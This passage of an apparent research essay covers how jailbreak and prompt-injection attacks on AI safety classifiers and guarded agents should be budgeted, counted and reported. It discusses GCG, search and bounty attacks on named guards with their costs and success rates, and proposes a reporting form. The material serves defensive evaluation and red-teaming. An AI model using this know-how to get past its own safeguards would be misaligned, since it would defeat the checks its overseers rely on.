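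A budget in dollars can combine computing, calls and labour, but it can still leave out expenses and constraints that matter to an attacker. Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58, based on the price of each attempt, the attempts per candidate and the number of candidates. This estimate excludes the salaries of the people who built the toolkit and assumes that the search can run to the end. If the company bans the account after 50 suspicious requests, the attacker needs new accounts, and a criminal may care more about staying anonymous than about the price. Secrecy is also valuable because a jailbreak keeps working for longer if the company has not noticed it.

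### Why evaluations do not convert into hours

Cost is one way to convert a GCG search into expert work. At the speed that Lee and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 4, 256,000 evaluations would take about six hours on one GPU if run one after another. If the GPU costs $2 an hour and the expert $100, the search costs about $12, the same as seven minutes of the expert's time. The costs are equal, but nobody would expect an expert to achieve in seven minutes what the search does, or the reverse.

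The number of human hours that gives the same chance of success as 256,000 evaluations depends on the defence. GCG defeated Llama Guard 4 on every prompt with a tenth of its usual budget, but it can't run against a guard with secret weights, where a person can still make progress. In the 2024 Scale AI study, people got about six times as many requests past one defence as the automated attacks did, but only about 1.3 times as many past another, so a conversion from evaluations to hours that fitted the first defence would be badly wrong for the second.

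The rate would not even stay constant for one guard and one expert. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran describe the success of automated attacks with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form,

success rate = ceiling × (1 − e^(−operations / scale)).

If an automated attack's success rate has a ceiling of 60%, more computing will not raise it past that. An expert may find nothing for 30 hours, then discover a strategy that works on almost every request. An extra 1,000 evaluations help most at the start of an automated search, while an extra hour of expert work may help most near the end. The two methods can also be combined, as when a person thinks of an approach and a program tries thousands of versions of it.

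### Should researchers cap the budget?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break, and they leave attack efficiency to later research. On this view, a low budget weakens the attacker and so makes the defence look better than it is. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, make a similar objection to tests of open models designed to resist harmful retraining. Researchers usually give the attacker a fixed amount of training, but anyone with the weights can train for longer.

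People who deploy classifiers usually need to know how much effort a break takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They argue that attackers weigh effort against gain, so a defence that makes attacks difficult enough can be as useful as one that makes them fail. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) caps the number of queries because attackers have to pay for queries and risk exposure if they repeatedly send suspicious ones.

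One verified success by an attack without a cap is enough to show that a defence can be broken. A failure doesn't show that the defence is secure, because a better attack may still exist and every search has a limit in practice. Nasr and colleagues, for example, allowed 800 queries on AgentDojo. A company also can't tell from the success rate in such a test whether to expect one break a day or one a year.

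A capped test can settle whether a particular attack succeeds within a particular budget. *TRACE* (2026) turns this into an average cost:

cost per success = average budget spent per request / success rate.

In the *Fair ASR* results on HarmBench, TAP averaged 16.2 calls per request on the smaller Llama model and succeeded on 91.5% of requests, or about 18 calls per success. On the larger gpt-oss model, it averaged 85.7 calls and succeeded on 22.5%, or about 381 calls per success. The success rates differ by a factor of four and the calls per success by a factor of 21. *TRACE* measures a defence by dividing the effort an attack requires with the defence by the effort it requires without it. This ratio is valid only for the attack and unit of effort used, and a more efficient attack would lower it.

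The strongest objection to measuring effort is that the lowest effort researchers have found is only an upper limit on what the best attacker would need, and a new attack can lower it at any time. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed against a particular defence, and they expect defences to be less robust against such attacks. They blame the misleading tests that Nasr and colleagues exposed on poor accounting of effort. That seems only partly right. PIGuard stopped every use of AgentDojo's fixed template because nobody had adapted the template to PIGuard, and a better count of operations would not have revealed the weakness.

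Supporters of equal budgets reply that almost any defence will fail against an unlimited attacker, so knowing that defences can be broken does not help a company choose between two of them. The two approaches hardly conflict for the detectors on AgentDojo, because those detectors can be broken and the median successful search needed fewer than 50 queries.

The disagreement matters more for a system like Anthropic's exchange classifier. It can be broken, but the one attack that got every question answered took 100 hours to develop, which would deter many people from trying. Once the attack exists, however, anyone who obtains a copy can use it with a single query until Anthropic blocks it.

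## How to state a threat model and an attack budget

Researchers who disagree about whether to cap the attack budget can still report their results in the same way, by giving the success rate at every budget up to the limit they used. Readers can then look up the rate after 50 queries, for example, or check whether the defence ever broke within that limit.

Chouldechova et al. recommend that researchers define success, the requests of interest and the conditions of the attack, and check that the test prompts are harmful. Nguyen et al. ask for equal numbers of replies, validated judges and failure rates after repeated tries. He et al. add a fixed stopping rule and a curve of success against budget. The following form combines these recommendations with the threshold and the false-alarm rate, which matter especially for guards.

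| Field | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version and date of the chat model and of every classifier in force | Crediting the guard with the chat model's refusals |
| Strictness | Threshold, false-alarm rate and the harmless text behind it | Mistaking a stricter guard for a better one |
| Goal | The requests or tasks, their origin and what counts as success | Comparing a missed prompt with a useful answer |
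| Access | Weights, scores or replies for each model; knowledge of the defence; feedback after each attempt | Treating two "black-box" attacks as equal when only one saw scores |
| Attacker | Algorithm and settings, attacker model, or the number, skill and pay of the people | Mistaking a weak attacker for a strong guard |
| Budget | Every unit used, including private computing | Making an attack look cheap by leaving out its main cost |
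| Counting rule | Tries behind each success, and what the successes are divided by | Comparing a one-shot rate with a best-of-K rate |
| Stopping rule | When the attack on each request ends, and when the study ends | Ending a test at a convenient moment |
| Judge | Who or what decides, with both error rates | Mistaking the judge's errors for successes or failures |
| Counts | Successes, failures, exclusions, repeated runs and intervals | Reading chance as a real difference |
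| Curve | Success at each budget up to the limit | Choosing the budget at which one attack happens to lead |

### Fields that are easy to fill in badly

A product name is not enough to identify the system that researchers tested. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so a later team may be testing something else. The software around the classifiers matters too, because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in it can create effective jailbreaks. They recommend testing the complete system. Outside researchers who cannot find out which classifiers are running should write "unknown", because a blank field could suggest that there were none.

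A false-alarm rate needs a description of the harmless text used to measure it. In the LADE study, Lee and colleagues gave the attacker the same budget against every guard but did not set the guards to the same false-alarm rate. LADE was more lenient than WildGuard on 1,500 ordinary questions, blocking two (0.13%) while WildGuard blocked about 22 (1.5%). But it was stricter on XSTest, a set of 249 harmless requests that can sound harmful, blocking 17 (6.8%) while WildGuard blocked two (0.8%). LADE's false-alarm rate also depends on the chat model whose probabilities it uses. On 1,000 harmless health questions, it blocked 3.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 13.7% with Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

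A defence can look perfect if it is too similar to the judge that scores the attacks. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the defence uses the judge itself to filter replies. The defence then blocks every reply that the judge would count as a success, so the measured success rate is zero even if the judge misses many harmful replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. They cite a finding that two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. They also suspect that gibberish suffixes, such as GCG's, produce more confused replies, which some judges wrongly count as successful attacks. If so, using the same judge for both attacks would still inflate GCG's success rate relative to that of a readable prompt.

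Researchers disagree about when an attack should stop. He et al. end it at the first reply that the judge accepts, but Nguyen et al. warn that stopping on a judge's verdict can change which replies the model generates. If the judge wrongly accepts the third reply, a person can later remove the false success, but nobody will know whether the tenth reply would have been a real success. Researchers could avoid this by checking each apparent success immediately and resuming the attack if it was false.

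The disagreement over units matters less if a paper lists all of them and defines each one clearly. For example, He et al. count every reply as a call to the target, even when one request returns several. Without that rule, an attacker could draw ten replies and report a single call.

The most useful record of the counts is a log with one line per attempt, listing the request, the attempt number, the guard's verdict and the judge's verdict. Another team can use it to calculate the one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate and the whole curve without repeating the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. These problems often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed logs.

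### Guidance from official bodies and MLCommons

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. The institute followed it in May with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the example, UK AISI tests the safeguards separately, combines the results and feeds them into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards would deter real misuse. The final result describes how much the safeguards slow attackers down, which is more useful to a company than an evasion rate alone. Combining the results is the difficult step, because the chat model's compliance rate has to be measured on prompts that got past the guard.

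The institute has also said that estimates of a new model's cyber risk should always be read together with the computing budget behind them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*. That warning concerns tests of what a model can do, but a low budget can similarly make a guard look safer than it is.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks provides standard terms for the access field. In comments on NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the US digital-rights group CDT (2024) asked for stronger advice on red-teaming. It wanted developers to include subject experts, teach red teams the common ways around safeguards, and let them attack the model in a realistic setting. It also wanted guidance on how developers should explain that their tests may not apply to products that other companies build on the model. These changes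 would improve the attacker and system fields but would not settle how to count a success.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap" in its version 0.5 jailbreak benchmark:

Resilience Gap = safe-reply rate without an attack − safe-reply rate under attack.

The same evaluators judge both sets of replies, which removes one common source of error. But a weak system can have a small gap, so readers need both rates as well as the difference. If one system's safe-reply rate falls from 98% to 78% under attack, its gap is 20 points. If another's falls from 70% to 60%, its gap is only 10 points, although it gives unsafe replies nearly twice as often under attack (40% against 22%).

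MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses publicly known attacks, so its results do not show how a system would do against an attacker who adapts to it. The gap it reports between safety with and without jailbreaks does not count false alarms, so a guard that blocked every prompt would have a gap of zero. Customers cannot use the results to choose a product because the benchmark does not name the systems it tested.

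MLCommons (2026) began version 0.7 with a taxonomy of attacks, which should make it clearer what a test covers. The method is limited to single-turn attacks through the public prompt interface. This makes tests easier to repeat but leaves out the longer conversations that most successful attackers in the Scale AI study used.

### Three published results on the same form

The table below shows the form filled in for Lee and colleagues' gradient attack on LADE, Nasr and colleagues' search attack on PromptGuard, and the bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The papers give no intervals for these results, so the 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

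| Field | Gradient attack on LADE | Search attack on PromptGuard | Constitutional Classifiers++ bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | LADE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PromptGuard with a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent | Two-stage classifier with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Strictness | Threshold encloses 90% of known harmful requests; 0.13% false alarms on ordinary questions | **Threshold and false-alarm rate not reported**; 72% of tasks completed, against 74% without a guard | **Threshold not reported**; 0.05% of real traffic flagged |
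| Success | Guard passes a harmful prompt | Agent carries out the planted task | One strategy answers more than five of eight weapons questions at half detail or better |
| Access | All weights; full knowledge of LADE | Guard's score and verdict; agent's output | Replies; practice questions and checklists; **knowledge of the classifiers not reported** |
| Attacker | GCG with a second objective | Evolutionary search using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bounty participants, for up to $35,000; **number and skill not reported** |
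| Budget | 25,600 candidates per prompt; **computing time not reported** | Up to 800 queries per sample; **cost of the attacker model not reported** | About 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours; **total paid not reported** |
| Counting rule | Share of prompts missed | Share of samples with at least one success | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
| Stopping rule | 200 steps; **early stopping not reported** | At most 800 queries; **early stopping not reported** | **Not reported** |
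| Judge | Not needed for a miss; **compliance not reported** | Automatic check, then manual checks; **error rates not reported** | Language model with checklists; **error rates not reported** |
| Count and interval | 26 of 50 (39% to 65%) | About 75 of 80 (86% to 97%) | 1 finding; 0.005 per thousand (0.0001 to 0.028) |
| Curve | **Not reported** | **Not reported for this guard**; median of 21 queries among successes | **Not reported**; the one finding took 30 hours |

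The gradient attacker tested up to 1.28 million candidates in total on private copies of the models. The search attacker sent at most 64,000 queries to the guarded agent. Bounty participants sent three times as many queries to Anthropic's system and worked for the equivalent of about 43 forty-hour weeks. They produced a single finding, but it had to be a strategy that worked on most of the questions, whereas the other two attackers could write a new prompt for every case.

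The fields that the papers do fill in also need careful reading. The 0.05% for Anthropic's system is the share of all queries that the classifiers would have refused, so it includes any refusals that were correct. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours from query times, using five-minute intervals, so two hours spent planning an attack without sending anything would have added nothing to the total.

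The missing curves are probably the easiest gap to fill. GCG produces a new suffix at every step, and the search scores every candidate it tries. The researchers could therefore publish curves from data the attacks already generate, if they saved it.

### Which comparisons are valid

Two guards can be compared if researchers run the same attack method against each, with the same budget, and set both to the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless text. For an adaptive attack, this means repeating the search for each guard instead of reusing prompts found against the other. The comparison between LADE and WildGuard meets all of these conditions except matching false-alarm rates. Any ranking also applies only to the attack that produced it. For example, MELON and Protect AI looked equally weak under automated search but very different against human contestants.

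Results for each request would make such comparisons more precise. LADE caught 24 of the adaptive prompts and WildGuard caught 11. If both guards faced the same 50 requests, as seems likely, the strength of the evidence depends on how many requests both guards succeeded on, which the totals don't show. If LADE succeeded on all 11 requests that WildGuard did, the remaining requests split 13 to 0 in LADE's favor. Equally robust guards would produce a split that uneven about one time in 4,000. If there was no overlap, the split was 24 to 11, which would occur about one time in 25.

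Comparing one guard before and after a change is also valid, as long as the attacker gets to adapt again. When Lee and colleagues gave LADE more reference examples, it caught 96% of the adaptive prompts, but that fell to 48% when the researchers re-optimised the attack. The other test conditions, which differed between Anthropic's bounties, should also stay the same.

A single verified success proves that a guard has a weakness, whichever kind of attack found it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this use of red-teaming, as an "existence proof", from measurement, and their objections to comparing rates mostly do not apply to it. A success also sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break the guard, but a failed attack does not set a lower limit. If a $60 attack breaks one guard and a different attack costing $10,000 fails against another, the second guard may still be easier to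 break.

Numbers in different columns of the table cannot be validly compared. The search succeeded on 94% of samples against PromptGuard and the gradient attack evaded LADE 52% of the time, but this does not show that LADE is stronger. Much better evidence is that Lee and colleagues attacked both guards with the same method and budget, and Prompt Guard 2 missed every prompt. The bounty's result is even harder to compare. One finding in 198,000 queries is 0.0005%, but dividing 52% by that number would be meaningless.

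### Why more access can go with a lower success rate

An attacker with a guard's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, simply by ignoring the weights. With the same guard and the same budget, therefore,

best possible success with weights ≥ best possible success without weights.

This is true of the best attack that exists, which researchers rarely find. They measure the attack that their search happened to find, and

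measured success ≤ best possible success.

Suppose the best attack with the weights would succeed on 95% of requests and the best attack without them on 90%. A poor gradient search with the weights might reach 50%, and a good language-model attacker without them 70%. The measured rates would then be in the opposite order without violating either inequality.

More access to a model does not always make an attack more successful. Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, on HarmBench requests. GCG, which needs gradients, succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning, which used the model's output probabilities but no gradients, succeeded 98% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but gradient access brought no advantage. In the Scale AI study, people with an ordinary chat window did far better than GCG with the model's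 weights, although they had more turns and more time.

A low white-box success rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard is robust. If a black-box attack does better with the same budget, the white-box search missed attacks that work. A high black-box rate is more informative, because an attacker with the weights could do at least as well. Researchers who want to estimate the risk from a leaked or public guard should run both kinds of attack, count a request as broken if either succeeds, and report the combined budget.

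### Does a full report help attackers?

Most of the information in such a detailed form would not help people attack a company's systems, though companies may object that it would. An attacker needs a prompt or a strategy that works, and the number of queries, hours and successes provides neither. Cunningham and colleagues published these figures and described two general weaknesses of their older classifiers that the newer design was meant to address. Nasr and colleagues went further and printed examples of successful attacks, but readers could have checked their counting without those examples.

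Some fields are risky to publish. A company that keeps its guard secret may not want to reveal the exact threshold. It can give the false-alarm rate instead, which is more useful to readers anyway because different guards score text on different scales. Publishing costs can also point attackers to the weakest product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names four models and reports that the cost of jailbreaking them differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Hiding the names, as MLCommons did, would have avoided this risk, but customers would not have known which models to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to publish the names and costs after the developers have had time to respond.

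Somebody still has to be able to check the results. Researchers can give the working attacks privately to the developer and a few independent testers, who can confirm that the attacks succeed and that the published counts are correct.
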